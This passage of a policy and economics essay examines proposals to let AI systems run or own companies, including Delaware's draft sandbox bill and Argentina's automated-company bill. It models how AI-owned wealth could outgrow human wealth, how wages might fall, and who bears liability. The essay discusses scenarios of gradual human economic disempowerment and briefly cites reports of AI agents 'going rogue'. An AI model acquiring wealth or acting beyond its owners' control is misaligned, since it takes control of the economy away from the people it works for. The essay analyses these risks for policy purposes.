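AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, each company would have 24 months to complete its test, and the act would expire 36 months after it became law unless legislators extended it. A committee with ten voting members would decide whom to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would have seats. Applicants could not appeal its decisions. The Secretary of State, or a person she chose, could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved.

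The text would let AICs have any lawful purpose except banking. Insurance and securities trading would be open to applicants who satisfied the committee and other laws, although Delaware Public Media describes the exclusion as covering financial services. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC might run a small nuclear power plant. He laughed and said "fair enough", but added that he did not think a company would actually do that.

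Those who deal with an AIC would have some protection. During the trial, it could do business only with other entities, not individuals, and would have to tell them beforehand about the trial, the liability shield and how to complain. However, its mistakes could still harm people who never dealt with it. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that the bill would exempt many of the records that participants submit from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The committee would have to publish a final report, but outsiders could not easily check it.

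#### Comer's letter and the state of the bill

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer about the proposal (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). His main concern, quoted in WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*, was that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also feared regulatory capture, in which companies with hidden influence over the rules use them to exclude competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November.

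The concern about influence has some basis. Nay's company leads the public-private partnership developing the industry framework for AICs, and Nay announced the plan with the official who would administer it. Delaware Public Media found that the state paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. But Nay was not on the subcommittee, and Griffith says its work was separate from the Secretary of State's. Meyer dismissed the timing of the letter, which arrived shortly before an election, and said the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

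Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the bill. According to Delaware Public Media, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Lawmakers return in January 2027, and some have become more cautious. When the legislature backed the sandbox programme, Senator Stephanie Hansen said it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. But in September 2026 she told WHYY that reports of AI agents going rogue gave her "a lot of pause".

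### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's bill is more conventional than the company with optional human shareholders that Milei described in the Financial Times. CNA reports that the bill would require an "automated company" to have a human administrator who oversees its operations. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would remain responsible for supervising the results. The company would be liable for damage its AI systems caused. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, compared the automated company to supermarkets without cashiers.

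The bill also covers decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members vote with digital tokens through software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. This form comes closest to Milei's description, but The Next Web reports that a human legal representative must still perform any act that needs a person's signature. A human promoter has unlimited liability for the organization's obligations when it is formed, and the organization must have a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. Token users would have to identify themselves, which Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, expects to deter an industry built on anonymity.

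These rules put people in management but do not settle who owns the profits, since an administrator has no automatic claim to them. The Next Web reports that the bill would let AI agents own and operate a company with no shareholders. If that is correct, an Argentine company could have a responsible human administrator but nobody entitled to its profits, which would make the AI the owner in economic terms. If the bill requires shareholders or token holders with a right to the profits, people would still own them. Delaware's draft does nearly the opposite by requiring an owner and removing the human manager.

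Requiring an administrator would probably prevent some harm, because a person who may have to answer for an AI system's decisions has a reason to check them. It would do less to stop wealth from accumulating without a human owner, since an honest administrator could supervise a profitable company for thirty years while it reinvested everything it earned.

The government submitted the draft in May 2026 to replace the 1972 general companies law. Congress had not passed it by early July, and The Next Web treated its passage as uncertain. The presidential spokesperson's office told CNA at the time that no companies or investment commitments were connected to the bill.

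### How one permissive jurisdiction can matter everywhere

A business can be governed by the company law of a place other than the one where it operates. In the United States, courts apply the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company is registered governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers. If a Delaware company has its only office in Ohio and a dispute arises over who may manage it, an Ohio court will normally apply Delaware law. The rule is useful because a company with customers in fifty states could not easily follow fifty sets of rules about its own management.

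Suppose that Ana's business becomes an AIC and sells a faulty booking system to a hotel chain in Ohio. Even if Ohio's legislature has never considered whether an AI system should manage a company, an Ohio court would look to Delaware law to decide whether the AI manager had authority and whether the company's owner is liable for its debts. The draft expressly applies Delaware law to both the company's internal affairs and its owner's liability. Under the draft, customers who receive the required disclosures would also have to bring disputes over the tested service in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

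Under this doctrine, Ohio could still apply its own law to fraud or to an injury on its territory, and it could tax the company's business there. A state can also pass laws against features of out-of-state companies that it doesn't want. California, for example, applies some of its own shareholder rules to outside companies that do most of their business there, but Delaware's Supreme Court declined to follow that statute in a 2005 case. A state that wanted to exclude AI-run companies would therefore need a clear law of its own, and some legislators have proposed such laws.

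Founders can sometimes choose between countries' company laws too. In the *Centros* case, a Danish couple registered a company in Britain, where they did not need Denmark's minimum capital, and then tried to open a branch in Denmark, where they planned to do all their business. The Danish authorities refused to register the branch. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against the authorities, because EU law let the couple choose the country with the easier rules. The ruling does not cover companies from Argentina, but many countries recognize foreign companies under treaties or their own law.

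### Why governments compete for registrations

Delaware earns money from registering companies, and most of the harm from a badly behaved company may fall outside the state. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees on the more than 2 million companies registered there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away with laws that favour management. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax under the draft. A hundred thousand AICs would bring in $100 million, roughly 5 per cent of what Delaware now collects from companies, though the small trial would bring in far less.

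The investor Mark Cuban urged governors who wanted more revenue to let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. His reason, quoted in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, was that "First to market makes a killing". Meyer replied to Cuban's post with "On it!" and a link to Delaware's sandbox initiative.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if America does not provide a supervised way to conduct autonomous commerce, that commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. This is a serious argument for trying a cautious law, and the draft is in some respects stricter than ordinary LLC law because it requires companies to hold capital and opens them to inspection. But any government could use the same argument to justify slightly looser rules than its neighbour's. LoPucki expected this competition to make effective regulation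 of algorithmic companies almost impossible.

There is little evidence that companies would move. Spotlight Delaware could not establish that any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. In Argentina, the corporate lawyer Maria Gisele Cano told CNA that more than a dozen entrepreneurs had contacted her about the bill, which suggests some interest but not that many companies would relocate. The investor Lan Xuezhao told CNA that AI entrepreneurs care most about the cost and supply of computing power. Demand could still grow quickly if AI systems became able to run whole businesses reliably, so weak demand now is not a strong reason to ignore the competition between jurisdictions.

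Delaware's position also depends on Congress leaving company law to the states. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, expects the liability shield to encourage riskier AI models and sees the proposal as a way to raise more money from registrations. He told Delaware Public Media that the state's registration business could end if the federal government took over corporate law.

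## How machine-owned wealth could outgrow human wealth

Under Delaware's draft, the profits of an AI-run company belong to its member. An AI owner would keep its profits and could reinvest them for as long as it stayed solvent. Josh Harlan warned about the long-run result in *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood*, a 2025 opinion article in The Hill. He thinks the public worries too much about AI systems escaping human control and too little about the rights the law might give them. He writes that systems that own property, enter contracts and hold financial assets could quietly become "an economic force that humans cannot easily challenge".

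Harlan gives the example of Uber's drivers, who take instructions from dispatching software, an observation he credits to a 2015 essay by the entrepreneur Peter Reinhardt. But Uber's shareholders own that software through the company and benefit from its profits. The example shows that software can direct people, but not that it can grow richer than them. For Harlan's prediction to come true, the wealth owned by AIs would have to grow faster than human wealth for decades.

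### Why an AI owner might accumulate faster

Suppose Ana's hotel-website business is worth $1 million and earns 10 per cent a year after all its costs, including servers and electricity. If Ana owns it and takes out 6 per cent of its value each year to pay her rent and her children's school fees, the business grows by 4 per cent a year and is worth about $7 million after fifty years.

An AI owner with the same business has no household to support, so it can spend the whole profit on computing power to run more copies of itself and build websites for more hotels. Each year it earns 10 per cent on a larger sum, and after fifty years it has about $117 million.

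The whole difference in wealth comes from spending, and Ana's spending gave her fifty years of comfortable living. The AI owner did not run the business any better, and Ana could also have rented more computers and run more copies of a system she owned.

An AI owner also does not die, but mortality reduces human wealth only if it makes people spend more. When Ana dies and her three children divide her estate equally, each gets a third of her fortune, but people as a group own as much as before. However, retired people often run down their savings, and heirs sometimes squander what they receive. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel on who would own the world's capital after full automation, describes such splurges as an important limit on the size of family fortunes.

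### The arithmetic of a growing share

Let *a* be the yearly growth rate of all the wealth that AI owners hold, and *h* the growth rate of all human wealth. Each year multiplies the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth by (1 + *a*)/(1 + *h*). If the ratio starts at R₀, then after *t* years it is:

R = R₀ × [(1 + *a*)/(1 + *h*)]ᵗ

The AI share of all wealth is R/(1 + R), where R is the ratio of AI-owned to human-owned wealth. If AI owners start with 1 per cent of all wealth, R is 1/99 and must grow 99-fold before they own half. If AI wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and human wealth by 4 per cent, R rises by about 5.8 per cent a year, so this takes about 82 years. The table shows how long it takes to go from 1 per cent to half for several pairs of growth rates.

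| Growth of AI wealth | Growth of human wealth | Years until AI owners hold 10% | Years until they hold 50% | Years until they hold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | never | never | never |
| 5% | 4% | 251 | 480 | 710 |
| 10% | 4% | 43 | 82 | 121 |
| 25% | 5% | 14 | 26 | 39 |

If AI-owned wealth grows at 10 per cent a year and human-owned wealth at 4 per cent, people still own nine-tenths of all wealth after 43 years, but they lose most of that share within another 80. A government that waited until AI wealth looked large would therefore have used up much of the time it had to act.

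Cutting the starting share a hundredfold, from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, only doubles the time AI owners would need, from 82 years to 164. Still, 1 per cent of the world's wealth is several trillion dollars, so the table starts when AI owners already hold substantial wealth.

The gap between the growth rates matters far more. If AI-owned wealth grows at 5 per cent a year and human wealth at 4 per cent, AI owners need 480 years to reach half of all wealth. If the rates are equal, their share never changes, however fast both sides grow. Harlan's prediction therefore depends on whether a gap would open and last.

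An owner's wealth grows by the returns it earns plus other income, such as wages, minus what the owner spends. The wealth of AI systems that own property could grow faster than people's if those systems earned higher returns or spent less.

### Which investors survive in a market

Economists have studied which human investors end up with the money when people with different habits trade with each other indefinitely. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes a market in which traders differ in patience and in their beliefs about what will happen. In its main example, either event A or event B occurs in each period, and traders can buy securities that pay out if A occurs or if B occurs. Each trader consumes a fixed fraction of her wealth and divides the rest between the securities according to her beliefs. Traders who gave the actual event a higher probability gain wealth relative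 to the others.

Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = log β − I

β is the discount factor, the weight that she puts on the next period's well-being compared with this period's. In the example, it is also the fraction of her wealth that she saves. The term I measures how far her beliefs are from the true probabilities, and it is zero if they are right. Any trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually vanishes, meaning her consumption falls towards zero.

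If two outcomes, A and B, are equally likely, a trader who gives A a 60 per cent chance loses about 2 per cent of her wealth a period relative to a trader with correct beliefs. She can offset this by being more patient. If she saves 98 per cent of her wealth each period and her rival saves 96 per cent, their wealth grows at about the same rate.

Saving a larger share of their wealth would be enough to give AI owners an advantage over people. If AI owners saved 99 per cent of their wealth each year and people saved 96 per cent, and both invested equally well, the AI owners' share of total wealth would rise from 1 per cent to half in about 150 years. Nobody would have to design an AI system to accumulate wealth, because among a thousand AI owners with different saving habits, the ones that reinvested most would come to hold most of the group's wealth.

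The survival result assumes complete markets, in which traders can bet on or insure against every possible event and can sell their future income. Real people cannot sell a lifetime of future earnings to a bank, so the impatient cannot spend it all at once. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the conclusion can fail in incomplete markets, where attitudes to risk can also affect who survives. *The Market Organism* also assumes that total income stays within fixed limits, and Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may not hold if it grows too quickly. An economy of self-copying machines might well do so, and the theorem therefore supports the AI owners' advantage only loosely.

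### Capital that no longer needs workers

In their analysis of a growing economy, Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to increase without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because as people accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. A worker with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. But once robots can do the work themselves, they argue, an extra machine stays useful however many there are, so accumulating capital no longer lowers its return and raises wages in this way.

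In such an economy, they argue, almost everything eventually belongs to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit to continuing. The Kelly rule, a formula for maximizing the long-run growth of wealth, gives roughly the right amount of risk. Under this rule, someone who can repeatedly make an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning should stake 20 per cent of her wealth each time. If she stakes everything each time, her expected gain is higher, but she will almost certainly be ruined.

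Trammell and Patel write about people and their heirs, but an AI owner could meet all of these conditions except starting out rich. They note that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. However, a family can make a similar commitment by setting up a trust that stops the heirs from spending the capital quickly, and a charitable foundation can commit itself to spending slowly. The advantage therefore belongs to patient owners in general, which would include some human institutions.

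Property rights could help AI systems become rich without starting wealth. Trammell and Patel observe that much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, and that founders and early employees share in it while most investors cannot. They expect this source of new fortunes to disappear when the entrepreneurs are AI systems, because somebody will own those systems. But if an AI system can own property, it could hold the founder's stake itself and become rich as human founders do now.

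### Whether people could buy into the growth

People could also invest in the new businesses. Trammell and Patel expect AI systems to manage everyone's investments, so that everyone gets the best advice their budget can buy. Ana's pension fund might then earn about as much as an AI owner with the same wealth, and the main difference between them would be how much they spend.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is less hopeful. It compares people to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but lost its dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. The most profitable assets were new ones, such as factories and railways. Landowners could charge industrialists rent, but they could not capture the whole gain because they knew much less than the industrialists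 about what a factory would earn on a particular site.

An index fund of today's large companies would also miss many new firms founded by AI systems, especially those that funded their growth from profits and never needed outside investors. Small investors can rarely buy shares in private firms, and Trammell and Patel report that these firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

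The LessWrong essay adds that if existing owners lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, that share eventually shrinks to almost nothing. It would halve in 69 rounds, or in about seven if they lost 10 per cent each time. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that AI systems receive everything the existing owners lose and never lose any of it. Some of the newcomers would probably be human, and AI owners could also make bad investments.

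One reader of the essay objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still rich on average. Another replied that only a small fraction of the old landowning class survives as landlords. A commenter more hopeful about AI argued that people would probably keep most of the capital if developers could build competitive AI systems fully loyal to their owners. On this view, the aristocrats would have kept their position if a proportionate share of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them.

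This objection is strong because loyal AI managers would remove most of the information advantage that the essay attributes to AI owners. But they would not make human owners spend less. If AI owners and people both earned a 10 per cent annual return, and people spent all their income from work plus 6 per cent of their wealth each year, AI owners would still need only 82 years to hold half of all wealth.

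### Competition and worn-out chips

Competition among AI systems would hold down their profits. If one system made large profits selling websites to hotels, others could copy the business and undercut it until prices were barely above the cost of the computing power. The hotels would then receive most of the benefit. The owners of chips and power stations could also do well, and if they were people, much of the AI systems' revenue would go to people. This protection for human wealth would weaken as AI systems bought their own chips and power stations.

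Computing power also loses value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips on which most large AI models run, depreciate by 30 per cent a year. An AI owner with $1 million of these chips would have to earn $300,000 a year after paying for electricity to maintain its wealth, and $400,000 to increase it by 10 per cent. A person who owns farmland has no comparable expense. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) lists how fast equipment wears out and differences in investment returns among the parts of Trammell and Patel's argument that are hard to keep track of. Human investors bear the same depreciation costs as AI owners, however, when their pension fund invests in a data centre.

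The spending gap could narrow as people become richer. Trammell and Patel point out that the rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than the poor. Someone whose wealth grows 25-fold might not spend 25 times as much, and human wealth would then grow at a rate closer to the return on capital. The gap could also narrow if AIs that own wealth began to spend money on projects of their own that earned nothing.

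### Taxing the machines' capital

A tax on AI wealth could close the growth gap. If AI-owned wealth grew by 10 per cent a year and human-owned wealth by 4 per cent, a yearly tax of about 5.5 per cent of AI owners' assets would keep their share of total wealth constant, even if people spent all the revenue instead of saving it. If the growth rates were 25 and 5 per cent, the tax would have to be 16 per cent.

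Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider the best tax rate on AGI systems' capital. In the later stage of their analysis, autonomous AGI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption. Taxes on wages and on people's purchases would then miss most of the economy, so the government taxes the systems' capital instead. They treat this as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now lets people consume more now but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later.

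In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate on AGI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4 per cent. More patient societies should therefore tax less and let the capital grow. In another version, where people are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later and AGI capital earns 20 per cent a year, the best tax rate is about 11 per cent.

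These tax rates are meant to make people as well off as possible over time, not to preserve the human share of wealth. If AI-owned wealth grew by 10 per cent a year before tax and human wealth by 4 per cent, a 4 per cent tax would only delay the point at which AI owners held half of all wealth, from 82 years to about 300. Under the 11 per cent tax in the faster-growing version, the machines' capital would still grow by about 7 per cent a year, and so would human consumption, which the tax would fund. People could live well in an economy they mostly did not own, provided that their governments could still collect the tax and the owners could not move their capital out of reach.

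### A smaller share and a lower standard of living

People can become richer even as their share of wealth falls. If AI-owned wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and human wealth by 4 per cent, human wealth is about 25 times its starting level by the time AI owners hold half of all wealth. If the rates are 25 per cent and 5 per cent, AI owners reach half after 26 years, when human wealth is about 3.6 times its starting level. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* predicts that people will live much better than they do now while their control of the economy declines steeply.

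Total human wealth can grow while many people own none of it. *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, summarizes a scenario in which capital earns all the income. In that scenario, people who own capital become very wealthy, and the rest may depend on charity or redistribution.

The human share also affects what people can buy. Factories can make more medicine or clothing if people want more, so how much of these goods people can buy depends on their absolute wealth. But for goods such as land, whose supply can't grow much, a smaller share of the world's wealth means people can afford less. If the price of land rose in line with the total wealth of people and AI owners, it would be about 50 times higher after the 82 years. People would have 25 times their original wealth but could afford only about half as much land.

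Blume and Easley's market is an extreme case because total income in it never exceeds a fixed limit, so a trader who loses nearly all her share of the wealth also loses nearly all her consumption.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, models people and machines as populations that both consume part of the economy's output. If machines are not very productive, they compete with people for resources, and as the machine population grows, the economy can support fewer people. If machines are productive enough to add more than they use, the economy can support more people. The Darden School of Business's account of his work, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describes the possible outcomes as unprecedented prosperity for both groups or an existential race between them.

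Trammell and Patel estimate that around 5 per cent of the world's income now goes to the owners of natural resources. They think this share could stay low for a long time, but expect it to approach 100 per cent if machines eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. If so, people's shrinking share of wealth might do them little harm for decades, but much more once they had to bid against AI owners for land and energy.

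## Whether people would still have something to sell

Most people live on wages rather than wealth, so owning a falling share of the world's assets would matter less to them if AI systems that owned property kept paying well for human work. Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade would keep the peace depends on people having something that AI systems want. They write that people could at first sell land and other possessions, but only until the AI systems had bought everything they could use. After that, people would have to sell their labour.

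### Absolute and comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage in a task if it can do the task at a lower cost than others. Salib and Goldstein think people could keep absolute advantages in a seemingly random set of jobs for longer than many expect. Training data for some kinds of work may be hard to get, and a robot with few sensors may handle delicate objects worse than a human hand. But they expect AI systems to eventually become better than people at every valuable task.

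The rest of their case depends on comparative advantage, which means giving up less than another producer would to make the same thing. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer, bills clients $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Her accountant, Betty, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour away from her clients would cost her $500.

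They then imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which does every job better than people. Each hour its chips spend steering a maintenance robot is an hour they can't spend finding primes. It would therefore do better to give a person something in exchange for looking after the servers, perhaps a vaccine formula that it can produce with little effort.

Alice is short of time, but an AI system can copy itself, so something else must limit it. If it is short of chips, hiring people frees some for other work, since people do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy to survive and the more efficient AI system would use less of it by doing the job itself. Salib and Goldstein therefore require that human workers use little of whatever limits the AI system, and that the system always has a valuable use for more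 of it. Under those conditions, trade can continue however capable the system becomes.

### How the price of computing power limits wages

Comparative advantage explains why both sides can gain from trade, but not how much people would earn. Suppose an AI system produces 10 reports an hour and a person produces 1. If an hour of AI time costs $1,000, because computing power is scarce and other customers would pay that much for it, each AI report costs $100. A client would pay a person up to $100 for the same report, so the person could earn up to $100 an hour despite working at a tenth of the speed.

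If an hour of AI time costs $2, each AI report costs 20 cents, and she can earn at most 20 cents an hour.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Most a person can earn in an hour | Most a person can earn in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $4,000 |
| $200 | $20 | $800 |
| $20 | $2 | $80 |
| $2 | $0.20 | $8 |

A client would gain by hiring her at any wage below the ceiling, so comparative advantage guarantees some trade in every row. But it does not guarantee a wage high enough to buy food, as the researcher Matthew Barnett points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends.

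The dollar figures exaggerate the fall in one respect. In every row, an hour of her work is worth six minutes of AI time. If AI systems could make everything she buys from computing power alone, her cost of living would fall along with her wage, and she would be no poorer at $2 than at $1,000. But producing food and housing also takes land and energy, so her standard of living depends on the price of computing power relative to the prices of both.

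Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of ten reports would fall from $1,000 to $2 in about two and a half years. Costs may not fall as fast for ordinary jobs, which differ from benchmark questions, and demand could keep the best systems expensive. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, compared with more than 3 billion workers worldwide. The same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so wages would probably fall first in work that the cheaper models can do.

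### What economic models predict for wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages in the long run if AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and the world's computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production and science as possible examples. He calls other work, perhaps hospitality or crafts, supplementary.

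AI systems eventually do all the bottleneck work in this model, though people may still do some of it alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes:

output = *v* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the world's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human labour, and *v* is the output per unit of computing power. A worker earns *v* times the computing power needed to replace her, which is the report writer's ceiling. People in supplementary work that AI systems don't do earn less than their ceiling, because otherwise someone would automate it.

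Ricardo's theory of trade may not mean that people would get more when one side is much larger than the other. The theory is often taken to mean that each side should specialize in what it does relatively best, but Restrepo argues that a huge country trading with a tiny one ends up making both goods, because the tiny country cannot supply enough. The huge country's own costs then set the prices, as the cost of an AI report does in the example.

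In the long run *v* settles at a fixed value, so wages stop growing while output keeps rising with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of total computing power.

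Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A small group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. In a competitive market, their wages equal what the rest of the economy would lose if they left. If they could produce more than that in the zone, moving there would raise total output, so the economy would not already be producing as much as it could.

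The result covers workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. If computing power is the main constraint, AI systems take over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If the main constraint is a lack of the right programs, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when a program becomes available for the last task she could do better than a machine.

The argument also assumes that nothing except labour and computing power is scarce. Workers in a zone without AGI would have to compete with everyone outside it for land and energy. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources just as they own their labour. But AI systems with property rights could buy the land, and its rent would then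 go to them.

In a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that the effect on wages depends on the pace of automation. In their model, automation reduces the work left for people, while new capital raises the value of the work that remains. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. Korinek expects wages to rise at first and then collapse suddenly once automation passes a threshold, according to *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of one of his talks.

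### Bidding for land and energy

Barnett's model includes the land that Restrepo's main result leaves out:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

*Y* is total output, *A* the level of technology, *L* the combined labour of people and AI systems, *K* capital and *W* land, whose quantity is fixed. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while technology stays the same, output grows less than a thousandfold, because each worker has less land to use. Wages fall by 29 per cent when *c* is 0.05 and by 75 per cent when *c* is 0.2. In the second case, technology would have to improve fourfold to make up the loss.

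Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages from falling for many years, since AI systems would also do research. He doubts this could last forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI systems would push wages down.

In a purely human economy, starvation puts a floor under wages, because it shrinks the workforce and so raises pay. AI workers would remove that floor, because they would still do the work if people could no longer afford food. Wages could then fall to the cost of the energy that runs an AI system doing the same job. Barnett's personal guess, which does not come from the model, is that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

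The cost of living could rise while wages fell. Suppose a wheat farmer pays $300 a year to rent a hectare, and a data-centre operator offers $3,000 to cover it with solar panels. If rent makes up a tenth of the price of bread, a tenfold increase in rent nearly doubles the price. An AI owner could do this legally by outbidding the farmer.

*Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) lists conditions that affect this competition. Two of them would each help people: that AI systems have no use for the natural resources that go into what people consume, and that AI systems need human labour to make something essential to them. Neither looks secure, because farms and data centres both use land and energy, and robots could eventually maintain the servers.

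In his other 2018 model, Korinek suggests that governments could guarantee a subsistence income, reserve some property rights for people, or steer technology in a less harmful direction. Reserving farmland for human owners would stop AI systems from buying it, but they could still rent it unless the law also restricted its use.

### Who receives the AI system's earnings

Giving an AI system rights changes who receives its earnings but does not directly change the wage ceiling. A client compares a person's price with the AI system's price, whoever owns the system.

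Suppose Ana used to earn $50,000 a year building hotel websites by hand, and an AI system now does the work and earns $80,000 a year after costs. If she owns the system, she is $30,000 a year better off, even though her labour has lost its value. If the system owns itself, she loses her $50,000 a year and receives none of the $80,000.

A web designer who worked for Ana and owned no part of the business would lose his wage either way. He might still do better if Ana owned the system, because she would spend some of the profit on restaurant meals or childcare, which people could sell her. Korinek and Lockwood point out that this difference shrinks when ownership is very concentrated. A few owners who already have all they want would reinvest nearly everything, much as an AI owner might. Human ownership of AI systems therefore protects most people only if many of them have a share.

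AI systems that own property could in theory raise people's wages by competing for chips, since an AI system with endless projects of its own would keep computing power expensive. But it would also bid for electricity, and it could spend its profits on building more chips, which would make computing power cheaper again.

Salib and Goldstein accept in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* that contract and property rights would move resources to AI systems, but they argue that AI systems allowed to keep their earnings would work harder, choose more valuable work and invent more. If AI systems consumed half of everything, people would still be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without the rights. This would take about 73 years if the rights raised annual growth from 5 to 6 per cent, and about 15 years if they raised it to 10 per cent.

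Their historical evidence falls far short of the doubling of output that this requires. They cite a study finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18 per cent. Serfs also held back effort because they got tired and their lords took what they produced. An AI system does not get tired, and whether it would hold back effort depends on its goals, which developers try to shape in training. The calculation also assumes that the AI share stops at half, but AI systems that reinvested more than people did would keep increasing their share. Salib and Goldstein would address the resulting inequality through taxes and redistribution.

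### Living on something other than an ordinary wage

People could live on investments. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off even as wages collapsed, because wages are only one source of income. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labour, so they have a commercial interest in the question. People without savings would need some other way to get a share of capital. Korinek and Lockwood discuss universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in AI companies, and public funds that invest in AI for all citizens. Neither would bring in much from an AI that owned assets itself and issued no shares.

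Landowners could gain from the same competition that made food expensive. In *AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz predict that if land limits growth, real wages will fall and the owners of land and similar resources will take all the gains. Governments could tax those gains and pay them out to tenants without reducing the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same reasoning to radio spectrum and orbital slots.

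Governments would need new taxes like these, because much of their revenue now comes from taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood show that as labour's share of income approaches zero, so does the most a government can raise from labour taxes as a share of output. A state that waited for wages to collapse before changing its tax system would have less money just when more people needed support.

Some work could keep its value because a person does it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that high pay depends on scarcity rather than the number of jobs, and that AI removes this scarcity. The effect is weaker where mistakes have serious consequences, where the law makes a human responsible, or where buyers will pay extra for human work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises the possibility that people who check what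 AI systems produce could also earn more as they become scarce, but its simplified model takes wages as given and so cannot predict how much more.

Restrepo argues that enough computing power could in principle make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system could match the best therapists in the world, never tired and was available at any hour. The argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. But he accepts that such a system might cost too much to be practical, and he thinks people may keep doing the work in hospitality, live performance and entertainment partly because it is costly to replicate. Audiences for a wedding singer or a football match are also paying partly for the human performer, and the cost of computing power does not limit what that performer can earn.

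Spending on such work could grow as a share of people's budgets as other things became cheap. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the twentieth century, when farming and manufacturing became far more efficient and shrank as a share of the economy. They also speculate that AI systems trained on human writing might prefer that people do certain tasks. Without such a preference, the customers would mostly be other people. A singer could then charge more if the audience lived on dividends or public payments than if it had lost its wages and owned nothing.

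## Who pays when an AI-run entity causes harm

AI systems can harm people who never agreed to trade with them. Suppose a fault in Ana's booking system leaks the card details of guests at hundreds of hotels, and thieves take $10 million. The guests could sue Ana, her company or the system itself, depending on which of them owns the business, and whichever expects to pay has a reason to prevent such a leak.

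### How the law deters a company

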